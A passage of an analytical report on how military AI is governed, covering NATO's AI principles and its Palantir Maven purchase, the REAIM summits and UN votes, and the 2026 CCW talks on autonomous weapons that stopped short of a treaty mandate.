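| Traceability | Staff understand the technology, and its methods can be audited | Systems are understandable, with ways to review them |
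| Reliability | "Explicit, well-defined uses", tested over the whole life cycle | "Explicit, well-defined use cases", tested over the whole life cycle |
| Governability | Staff can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Nearly the same wording |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it | "Proactive steps" to minimise it |

This is an example of reusing agreed language, with the words supplied by NATO's largest member, the United States. The main addition is the principle on lawfulness. France may have asked for it, since its 2019 strategy for military AI had put respect for international law first, but NATO has not published drafts that would show whether it did.

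The principles impose few new restrictions. NATO describes them as a baseline that does not affect or replace existing obligations. They require "appropriate human-machine interaction" but do not mention autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Poland and Germany want different rules on such weapons, and both could accept this text without changing their positions.

NATO leaders endorsed a revised strategy in Washington in July 2024, mainly in response to generative AI. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) pointed out that the official summary had few details. The six principles stayed the same, but the summary lists new goals, such as a network for testing AI, greater compatibility "between all AI systems throughout the Alliance", and steps to build AI into the forces that members promise under NATO's defence planning. That last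 goal gives the strategy some practical weight, because NATO regularly reviews whether members have delivered those forces.

The revised strategy also recommends that responsible adoption reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI". The United States led that resolution, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. NATO thus drew on the authority of a text that every UN member had accepted, although the text was deliberately limited to AI outside the military domain.

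### The review board and the missing standard

To put the principles into practice, ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. Each NATO member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. Middle powers therefore have the same representation as the United States, but the board has little authority. According to NATO (2022), the leaders of AI projects within NATO's own organisation periodically assess themselves against the principles. National armed forces can use the board's advice if they wish. The board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

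The board's most important task was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. Work began in February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), updated this November, still describes the board as the centre of the alliance's work on responsible AI. Its timeline, which runs to July 2026, lists the start of work on the standard but not its completion, so NATO either has not finished the standard or has given it little publicity.

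The alliance has paid more attention to speed. At The Hague in June 2025, leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months. Dublin City University's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026) notes that the Ankara declaration of 8 July 2026 has only six clauses, compared with nearly forty points in 2024. One sentence in NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) deals directly with AI. It commits members to build a "transatlantic warfighting cloud", a shared computing network for military data, and to adopt "powerful AI models", but does not mention responsible use.

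Türkiye hosted the Ankara summit and had long wanted its allies to lift restrictions on arms sales to it. In the declaration, the allies promise to keep working to remove "defence trade barriers among Allies". Removing them would serve Türkiye's interests and help its drone makers, but the promise repeats one from the 2025 summit in the Netherlands, so Türkiye's role as host cannot explain it. No public evidence connects any of the Ankara text on AI with a particular middle power.

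### Why no one has held out over AI

There is no documented case of a NATO member delaying or blocking an alliance text on AI to win a concession. A government may have used the silence procedure to get a phrase removed without anyone outside the alliance noticing, but a long dispute like the one over Sweden's accession would be hard to hide.

A veto is useful when the other members badly want a decision and cannot get it another way. In 2022 they wanted Sweden to join NATO, which required a unanimous decision. If Türkiye had instead blocked NATO's AI strategy, the United States could have kept using its own principles, and any other member could have copied them. The strategy also did not need ratification, so a holdout would have had only one chance to block it instead of two. Governments with doubts about military AI had little reason to object, since the strategy left decisions about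 its use to their own forces.

This could change if NATO's decisions on AI became more expensive or more intrusive. The warfighting cloud will probably require such decisions, because members will have to agree on who pays for it, which companies run it and who can see the data. In November 2026 the NCIA, NATO's communications and computing agency, was already planning for €2.7 billion in business opportunities over two years, according to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026). Those opportunities cover more than AI, but they would give a member something to bargain for.

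### American software at headquarters

NATO's most important AI purchase so far is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into a picture of the battlefield, and helps officers plan operations and choose targets. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) dates the contract to 25 March 2025, only six months after NATO set out what it needed. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). American commands around the world already used the system.

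The main user of Maven Smart System is SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium. Janes reports that NATO also installed Maven at its command in Brunssum in the Netherlands. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) describes work to build it into exercises. In June 2026 NATO declared the system technically ready for full operational use.

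By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was also considering a contract for NATO's unclassified networks, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. In November, Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators had built and used AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help. Some parts of NATO also use a European product, SitaWare, which is command software from the Danish company Systematic.

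Germany and France have refused to adopt Maven for their own forces. The head of Germany's cyber command said in April that it was "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. Neither government is known to have tried to stop NATO from buying Maven. They seem to have accepted its use at NATO headquarters, and they did not need to negotiate to keep it out of their own forces.

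Their concern grew in October 2026, when Ukraine reported restrictions on its military Starlink service. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered interceptor drones. Explanations conflicted, but Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries. In response to such concerns, Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, said that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off, and that customers could run it without Palantir's staff (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system as Europeans*).

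That answers the simplest version of the fear, but it doesn't settle what would happen to updates, repairs and the AI models within the system after a serious quarrel. NATO's version uses large language models, and the American order against Anthropic in June showed how quickly foreign users could lose access to one. A copy installed on NATO's own computers would be harder to withdraw than an online service, but it would become outdated.

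### The pull of compatibility

European members depend on the United States for more than software. They rely on American satellites, intelligence, aerial refuelling and troops, and several host American nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, which gave its allies an idea of what they might lose in a dispute with Washington. A European government that wanted to resist an American proposal on military AI would have to consider this dependence, even if the rules gave it a veto.

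Allied forces also have to exchange data while they fight. Groups of national experts at NATO write the technical standards for this, and each member decides whether to adopt them, sometimes with reservations. Members are legally free to decline a standard, but their aircraft may then be unable to receive a target's position from an ally, which puts them under pressure to conform. Because the United States has the most equipment in service, other members usually have more reason to match its equipment than it has to match theirs.

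European governments are now testing how far they can move away from Palantir. According to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, which carried a Reuters report of November 2026:

| State | Plan |
|---|---|
| France | A national platform called Arcadia, with several suppliers, ready for use in the field by mid-2027 |
| Germany | A data platform from 2027, with a shortlist that leaves Palantir out |
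| Netherlands | A European replacement for the Palantir software it uses, within two years |

A person familiar with the German plan said the options would not equal Palantir's software but could do about 80 percent of what was needed within a year. The Dutch arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, complained that Europe's knowledge was "very fragmented". If each government builds its own system, it gets more control over its data, but the alliance has more systems to connect. InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026) reports that the head of the German army, Christian Freuding, has asked whether the different platforms will work together smoothly.

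If these three countries agreed on common ways of exchanging data, NATO would have a strong reason to make Maven compatible with them. That would probably give the countries more influence over military AI than further negotiation over the wording of principles. They have not announced such an agreement, and Britain instead signed a three-year deal with Palantir in 2025.

Smaller members have found a role in testing. Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden agreed in 2025 to create a network of NATO ranges for testing new technology. Latvia's range for drones and other uncrewed systems ran its first test campaign in March 2026. At Ankara, members also announced more than $40 billion of spending over five years on defences against drones, and a marketplace for NATO-tested systems. A country that runs the tests can help decide what counts as good enough, and its own companies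 learn early what buyers want.

Some NATO projects can go ahead without every member. For example, 24 of the 32 members put money into the €1 billion NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in new companies. The United States, France and Canada were among those that did not.

### NATO members at the UN

NATO has no vote at the UN and does not tell its members how to vote there. In recorded votes on military AI, members agree on general texts and divide over those that point towards a treaty.

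In November 2024 the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions, for a Dutch and South Korean resolution on AI in the military domain. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to such systems and asked states for their views. Russia and North Korea cast the two votes against it, and no NATO member abstained.

Autonomous weapons divide the alliance more. The First Committee's first resolution on them passed in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and nearly all its allies supported it, while Türkiye, a large producer of armed drones, abstained. Two years later the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution calling for work towards negotiations. This time the United States voted against, as did Russia. Poland joined Türkiye in abstaining, and most of the other 29 NATO members voted in favour.

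The rest of NATO did not follow the United States when it changed its position between 2023 and 2025. Even Poland, which depends heavily on American protection, only abstained. But voting for such a resolution does not oblige a government to accept a treaty later.

Proposals for actual rules divide the members along different lines. Britain, Canada and Poland endorsed the American-backed draft articles of 2023, while France, Germany and several other members had backed a different proposal in 2022. Finland and Sweden also supported the 2022 proposal when they were waiting to join NATO, and neither has had to abandon that position since becoming a member.

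## Did the middle-power summits on military AI change anything?

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, put military AI on the UN's agenda. They led to the two countries' resolution on the subject, which no NATO member opposed in 2024. The subject stayed on the agenda after the United States turned against the effort. There is no well-documented case of an armed force changing a weapon, a training course or a purchase because of the summits.

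### Three summits, three documents

The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The CCW talks covered only autonomous weapons, while armies were also adopting AI for intelligence, planning and logistics. The summits dealt with all of these uses, and companies, researchers and campaigners attended alongside governments.

REAIM has no voting rule. The hosts consult other governments and settle a text, and each government then decides whether to endorse it. A holdout therefore can't block the text, whereas it could in NATO or the CCW. But it also loses nothing by staying away.

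| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Netherlands | South Korea | Spain |
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsements | More than 50 | More than 60 | 35 on 5 February, 40 by 26 February, 45 by July |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

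The 2023 Call to Action was a short, general document that asked governments to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law, and invited them to develop national strategies. The 2024 Blueprint listed twenty actions covering AI's effect on international security, responsible use and future rules. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, China declined to endorse the Blueprint mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The article also says that the Blueprint gave little guidance on carrying out its actions, and that the organisers of the third summit wanted to correct this.

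Pathways to Action, which REAIM (2026) produced in A Coruña, reads more like instructions for a defence ministry. It asks governments to train operators and their commanders before a system enters service, to write testing requirements into procurement rules, and to keep records that let investigators reconstruct what a system did. Each government should also consider naming an official responsible for military AI, according to the document, and software that advises commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Pathways to Action also warns that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence could arrive faster than the methods for checking such systems.

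Much of this is optional. Under the document, governments should "consider" risk assessments and share information "where consistent with national security". They should also conduct legal reviews to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before an army uses it, but most of the endorsing states already had to do this under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

### Why fewer governments signed

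Spain's summit had more than 1,500 registered participants (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI*, 2026). But only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the document on the closing day, Waldersee reported for Reuters (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). RSIS, a Singaporean research institute, counted 40 on 26 February (*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, 2026). By July the list had 45 names, still at least a quarter fewer than in Seoul (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026).

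Several delegates told Waldersee that strained relations between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about their future, had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. President Trump had been threatening to take Greenland only weeks before. RSIS analysts give more weight to the summit's delay. It was due in the second half of 2025, and they think governments lost momentum while they waited.

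States probably did not lose interest during the delay, since 167 of them voted for a UN resolution on military AI in December 2025. The postponement may instead have done its damage by moving the summit into the weeks of the Greenland dispute. It also meant that governments met less than a month after the US defence department published a new AI strategy, which called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and allowed "any lawful use" of AI, with no further limits.

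The text may also have put governments off. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) also links the absences to the more detailed measures, but notes that no government had officially explained its choice.

Some analysts suggest that the newer UN process drew governments away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions themselves and meant them to complement the summits. But whatever the sponsors intended, a foreign ministry that had voted for the UN resolution in December could easily have decided it had done enough on the subject.

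Spain's list includes 22 of the EU's 27 members. The missing five are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia, rely heavily on American protection and were leaving the landmine treaty at about the same time. They may have stayed off the list to avoid annoying Washington, or because they didn't want any limit that Russia would not share. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the second worry as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed the document, as did Denmark, the target of Trump's threats over Greenland.

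Transatlantic tension also does little to explain why India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are not on the list. It probably explains some of the European hesitation, and Waldersee's report is the only direct evidence of governments' motives. The more demanding text probably reduced support further, because the hosts were asking for more just when the United States had stopped promoting the process.

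### What the experts recommended

The Dutch government had given an international group of experts, the Global Commission on REAIM, two years to turn the summits' principles into advice. Its report, *Responsible by Design*, appeared in September 2025. RSIS compared the report's five main recommendations with the A Coruña text:

| Recommendation | In the A Coruña document? |
|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Yes |
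| Adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life | Yes |
| Agree a binding rule on human control over the use of nuclear weapons | No |
| Set up a permanent forum for dialogue | No |
| Create a central network of experts to help states build skills | No |

The governments kept the recommendations that each could carry out alone and dropped those that needed a treaty or a new institution. RSIS finds this unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and new institutions cost money.

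The comparison slightly understates how far the document meets the fifth recommendation. The document supports regional centres of excellence, "knowledge-sharing hubs" and directories of contacts, which would serve some of the same purposes without a central network. Just Security rates the text as a whole more favourably, and says it echoes many of the commission's recommendations. Both judgements can be right, because the commission made many smaller technical proposals besides its five main ones.

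### From the summits to the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea brought military AI to the UN General Assembly's First Committee within two months of the Seoul summit. *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) says the Dutch wanted better global agreements on the military use of AI. A UN resolution could also answer the complaint that the summits left out many states. The committee approved the text by 165 votes to 2. It then became General Assembly resolution 79/239, and the UN secretary-general began collecting governments' views for a report.

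In the summer of 2025, the UN Secretary-General's report recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea asked for much less in their second resolution, 80/58, which called for a single three-day meeting in Geneva. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, would support the meeting and write a summary of it.

The United States had voted for the first resolution, but under the Trump administration it voted against the second, saying that it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The meeting was only a three-day discussion, but Just Security thought it appeared to prepare the way for a formal working group open to every UN member, so the American worry about where the talks might lead had some basis.

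Published tallies of the committee's vote on 6 November 2025 differ. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 166 to 5, while Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* gives 163 to 5, both with 5 abstentions. The official UN record of the full Assembly's vote in December shows 167 in favour and 5 against. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. China was not among the five, although it had refused to endorse the Seoul document.

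India voted for a UN resolution as a whole but abstained in separate votes on two of its paragraphs. India does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict, where it says humanitarian law applies, according to *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025) by its Permanent Mission to the UN. The A Coruña document also refers to human rights law, but governments can only endorse it as a whole or stay out. Some governments missing from Spain's list may therefore object to only a few lines of the text.

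The Geneva meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, the same three days as the G7 summit in Évian. The United States did not attend, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Experts described how American forces had used Palantir's Maven system to help find targets in Iran between February and April. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary promise to keep it out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants did not agree on what to do, but most wanted more talks, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed using the summer to work out what the General Assembly could do next.

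On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour, according to Seoul's official news site (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, which is closer to the permanent forum that the governments had left out in A Coruña. It had six more supporters than in 2024, although the United States had changed sides since then.

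Nearly four times as many states supported this resolution as had endorsed the Spanish document. The resolution mainly commits them to keep talking, while the Spanish document asks them to change how their armed forces buy and use equipment. The gap probably reflects many states' reluctance to go beyond talks.

Diplomats may soon have less time for the UN process. A Just Security article predicted that if the CCW failed to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, some states would seek a treaty through the General Assembly, and would then be unlikely to agree to a second formal process on military AI in general. The CCW's parties failed to agree on treaty negotiations in November 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea may therefore have to merge their project with the one on autonomous weapons or delay it.

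### The American declaration

The United States used the first REAIM summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, governments should review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test systems for "explicit, well-defined uses" and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

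The American declaration complemented REAIM's Call to Action. It was more specific, and its supporters held a full meeting and set up working groups to discuss how to apply it. The two efforts competed mainly over leadership. China could sign the Dutch and South Korean Call to Action without accepting an American document, and it did so in 2023. Many allies endorsed both texts, so the competition seems to have harmed REAIM little.

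The declaration's process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security. The endorsements remain on paper, but the working groups that made the declaration useful are gone. Just Security suggests REAIM could take over their practical work. REAIM has proved harder to stop because three governments have hosted it in turn and two of them also lead the UN resolutions.

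Washington's general objection to international rule-making explains why the United States stayed out in 2026 better than the level of detail in Spain's A Coruña text does. The text's provisions on legal reviews, training and testing for defined uses had all been in the American declaration, and it contains a version of the American phrase about well-defined uses.

### Effects on armed forces

Many of the governments that endorsed REAIM's documents also belong to NATO, which adopted its AI principles before the first summit. If one of these governments now tests its military AI more carefully, the reason could be NATO, the American declaration, its own lawyers or a bad experience with a supplier. Evidence of REAIM's influence would have to be a national policy that cites it, or a new practice in a country that previously had no policy.

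Such effects are most likely outside NATO. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, advised all three host governments and ran regional meetings for them, with Kenya hosting the African ones in 2024 and 2025. UNIDIR (2026) says these meetings made the international debate relevant to regions and individual countries. It also published a collection of existing national policies, which a defence ministry without one could copy. Help with writing policy is weaker evidence of an effect than a changed rule or a cancelled purchase would be, and UNIDIR has an obvious interest in describing its own work as useful.

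Work with companies is at an earlier stage. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for firms that make military AI, with contributors from Microsoft and Hitachi America. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that UNIDIR was still consulting companies about the guidelines in October 2026.

That October, UNIDIR was also preparing to launch a forum on military AI, as part of a centre it had opened in the summer. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all gave money to the centre. The United States had boycotted the Geneva meeting and Russia had opposed binding rules there, but both helped pay for research and discussion that committed them to nothing.

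### Can norms take hold without the superpowers?

RSIS argues that the loss of American and Chinese support need not make REAIM irrelevant, because middle powers started it and can keep it going. The landmine treaty gives this view some support, since the United States largely followed the ban for years without joining. Middle powers can also influence companies through their purchases. Twenty-four of NATO's 32 members are on Spain's list of endorsing governments, and several buy from Palantir and other American companies. If they all required the same test results and records in their contracts, those companies would have a commercial reason to provide both, whatever Washington thought of REAIM. The endorsing governments have not announced such a shared requirement.

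Just Security is more pessimistic about a worldwide norm because no major military power is now strongly engaged in the process and much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States. Compliance would also be harder to check than with mines, since an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer seriously considered a computer's recommendation or approved it in two seconds.

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different kinds of rule. Testing and training can benefit an army even if its enemies do neither, because an unreliable targeting system may hit its own side or waste ammunition. Such practices could therefore spread without American or Chinese endorsement. But they take time, and there was pressure at A Coruña to cut that time. Speakers on the opening panel recommended faster military procurement to keep up with AI.

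Limits on how an army uses a working system are harder for one country to keep on its own. If its officer needs five minutes to check a target and the enemy's software needs ten seconds, the officer's side may lose the engagement. Brekelmans's dilemma is real in that case, and the governments closest to Russia have the most reason to worry about it.

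## Why did the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons stop short of a treaty mandate?

The CCW's Review Conference of November 2026 produced no treaty mandate because any party could block one, and both Russia and the United States opposed negotiating binding rules. On the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up their demand for binding rules to win over both governments, but Russia then rejected even the word "negotiate". The 128 parties agreed that experts would draft an "instrument" by 2028 and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

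### From the first talks to a common text

The CCW's parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A Group of Governmental Experts, which every party can join, then took over. In 2019 the parties endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. The next Review Conference, in 2021, only extended the talks. In a joint statement published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2021), Switzerland, South Africa, Sweden and others said that the end of the group's work that year had "disappointed us deeply".

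In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that rejected one work on the same text. The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the group and revised a single draft, the "rolling text", after each round of comments. Reaching Critical Will reported that by early 2026 he was urging delegations not to raise new ideas and planned to skip the usual opening speeches at the March session. Opening the final session, he reminded delegations of the mandate's wording and added "nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations transcript, 2026).

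Brazil meanwhile gathered support for the Dutch draft. In September 2025 it spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that more than 70 held that view a year later. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of all CCW parties.

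The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and Türkiye's delegate called the elements a "solid basis" for further work. But American and Russian negotiators had removed several safeguards from the draft, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026), lists three of them:

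- Autonomous weapons should work predictably and reliably.
- Users should take ethical considerations into account.
- A person should review targets identified by AI before an attack.

The same commentary describes about 15 hours of closed talks, to which the United States and Russia each brought around ten lawyers, almost twice as many as other delegations. Smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes to the text. Reaching Critical Will noted that a draft from the start of the year already lacked previously agreed language on predictability and reliability, and that some participants wanted it restored.

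### What 163 states voted for

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. In September, six governments co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for them to start in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). On 29 October the First Committee approved a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

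The resolution called for an "instrument", which could be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The other published counts show that support falls when the question is more specific.

| States | What they supported | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Negotiations on "an instrument" | First Committee vote |
| 130 | A binding instrument, in their stated positions | Campaigners |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one, halfway through the November conference | Campaigners |
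| More than 70 | Negotiations based on the experts' text | Campaigners |

Reports that 163 states wanted a treaty would therefore be wrong. But if all 98 states in the third row belong to the CCW, they make up more than three-quarters of its parties, and a forum that decided by vote would probably have approved a treaty mandate.

### What each government wanted

The parties had several proposals for the experts' next mandate. Løvold (2026), *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes the most ambitious one, which seven countries submitted in October. The proposal specified no prohibitions, which left the hardest disagreements for the negotiations. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable.

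| Who | Proposed task | Legal form | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a protocol | Binding | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peru, as committee chair | Negotiate a protocol | Binding | 30 days over 2027 and 2028 |
| France | Write a "hybrid document" | Partly binding | Not reported |
| Germany | Write an "international instrument" | Open | Not reported |
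| United States | Discuss voluntary guidelines | Non-binding | Five years |
| Russia | Continue discussions | Non-binding | Open-ended |

Britain's position was close to those of France and Germany. It did not vote against the October resolution, but two EU diplomats told Politico that it resisted binding rules, along with the United States, Israel, Türkiye, Japan and South Korea (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Their account is anonymous and comes from governments with their own views on a treaty, so it deserves some caution, but it fits what most of these countries had done before.

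Israel made its opposition public by voting against the resolution. Türkiye had abstained on earlier resolutions and praised the September text while the text's legal status was undecided. In 2024, Japan had joined Australia, Canada, Estonia and others in proposing draft articles "on the basis of" humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Such rules mostly restate what is already illegal. South Korea, which faces a large North Korean army, has preferred the voluntary guidance of the REAIM summits.

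India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but not against this one. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on international law and favours a treaty, still named India among the "key opponents of negotiations" in September, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

China's position is the hardest to classify. It has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But in a 2022 paper, it defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that few armies would want one. Among other things, the weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and learn to do things its makers had not expected. China did not vote against the October resolution, and Løvold does not name it among the states that held up the final text. It could probably accept a treaty that banned only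 weapons meeting its definition, and it had no need to block a stricter one while Russia and the United States were doing so.

American allies that disliked binding rules could also wait for the United States or Russia to object, and so avoid the blame themselves. If both countries had agreed to a protocol, one of these middle powers might have had to object openly.

### Russia's objection to observers

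The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. In November 2023 Russia objected to the participation of observers, and the annual meeting took place informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. Russia did much the same a year later (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In 2025 the parties cut the meeting to 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. The Ugandan diplomat who presided had accepted the job on that understanding.

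Four days before the 2026 conference, Russia began blocking the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war. According to Løvold (2026), *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Russia's conditions were that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that the whole observer segment stop if any party complained of a breach. Ireland, speaking as president of the EU Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany argued that it would take powers away from the conference president. Britain, Panama and the United States also objected, so Washington and Moscow were not working together on this point.

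On 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference. The parties negotiated informally instead, which kept the talks going that week but largely gave Russia what it wanted, because observers had to stay outside. The 27 EU governments could still speak for themselves, but the Red Cross and the campaigners could not follow the drafting or tell the press which delegation was removing which text.

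Russia may have cared more about silencing the EU than about autonomous weapons, since it had also stopped the two meetings on other subjects. The dispute took up time that supporters of a treaty needed.

### The last night

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of the closed talks. He works for Lex International and relied partly on what delegates told him, but the sequence of drafts is specific:

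| Time | Main wording |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" are in brackets, with weaker alternatives beside them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
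| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone |

The mixture of binding and non-binding provisions resembles France's "hybrid document", so the French idea was probably used as a compromise between a protocol and no commitment. The compromise lasted only a few hours. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Nobody in Geneva could check this claim, and it left the other delegations with only a weaker text to offer him.

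Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours before the deal, which came at about 4:30 in the morning. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they did so because they feared leaving without an agreement. The experts' mandate was about to expire, and without a decision the CCW would have had no process on autonomous weapons.

### Russia alone, or Russia and the United States?

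Press reports differ on who blocked the mandate. The Guardian's account, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), attributes the collapse to Russian objections. Jurist blames both countries, as does CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

No official record can fully settle this, because the decisive talks were informal and the conference's final document gives only the result. The public evidence against the United States is that it voted in October against moving to negotiations and proposed at the conference that the parties spend five years on optional guidelines. Under a consensus rule, one government that holds to such a position can prevent a treaty mandate. According to Løvold, the majority made its concessions on Friday night to bring in both countries, and had already removed the commitment to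 a binding protocol by 2:00.

Russia and the United States therefore both prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Only Russia seems to have rejected the weaker offer at 2:00 to start negotiations on an instrument of unknown legal status. The United States may have been ready to accept that offer, or may have let Russia refuse first.

### What the parties agreed

The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). A later CCW meeting would have to approve the text. Any party can therefore object both while the experts are drafting and when the parties decide whether to adopt the text.

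A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. But the autonomous weapons experts, unlike that committee, have no instruction to write a convention, so a government that dislikes a paragraph can say that it never agreed to negotiate rules.

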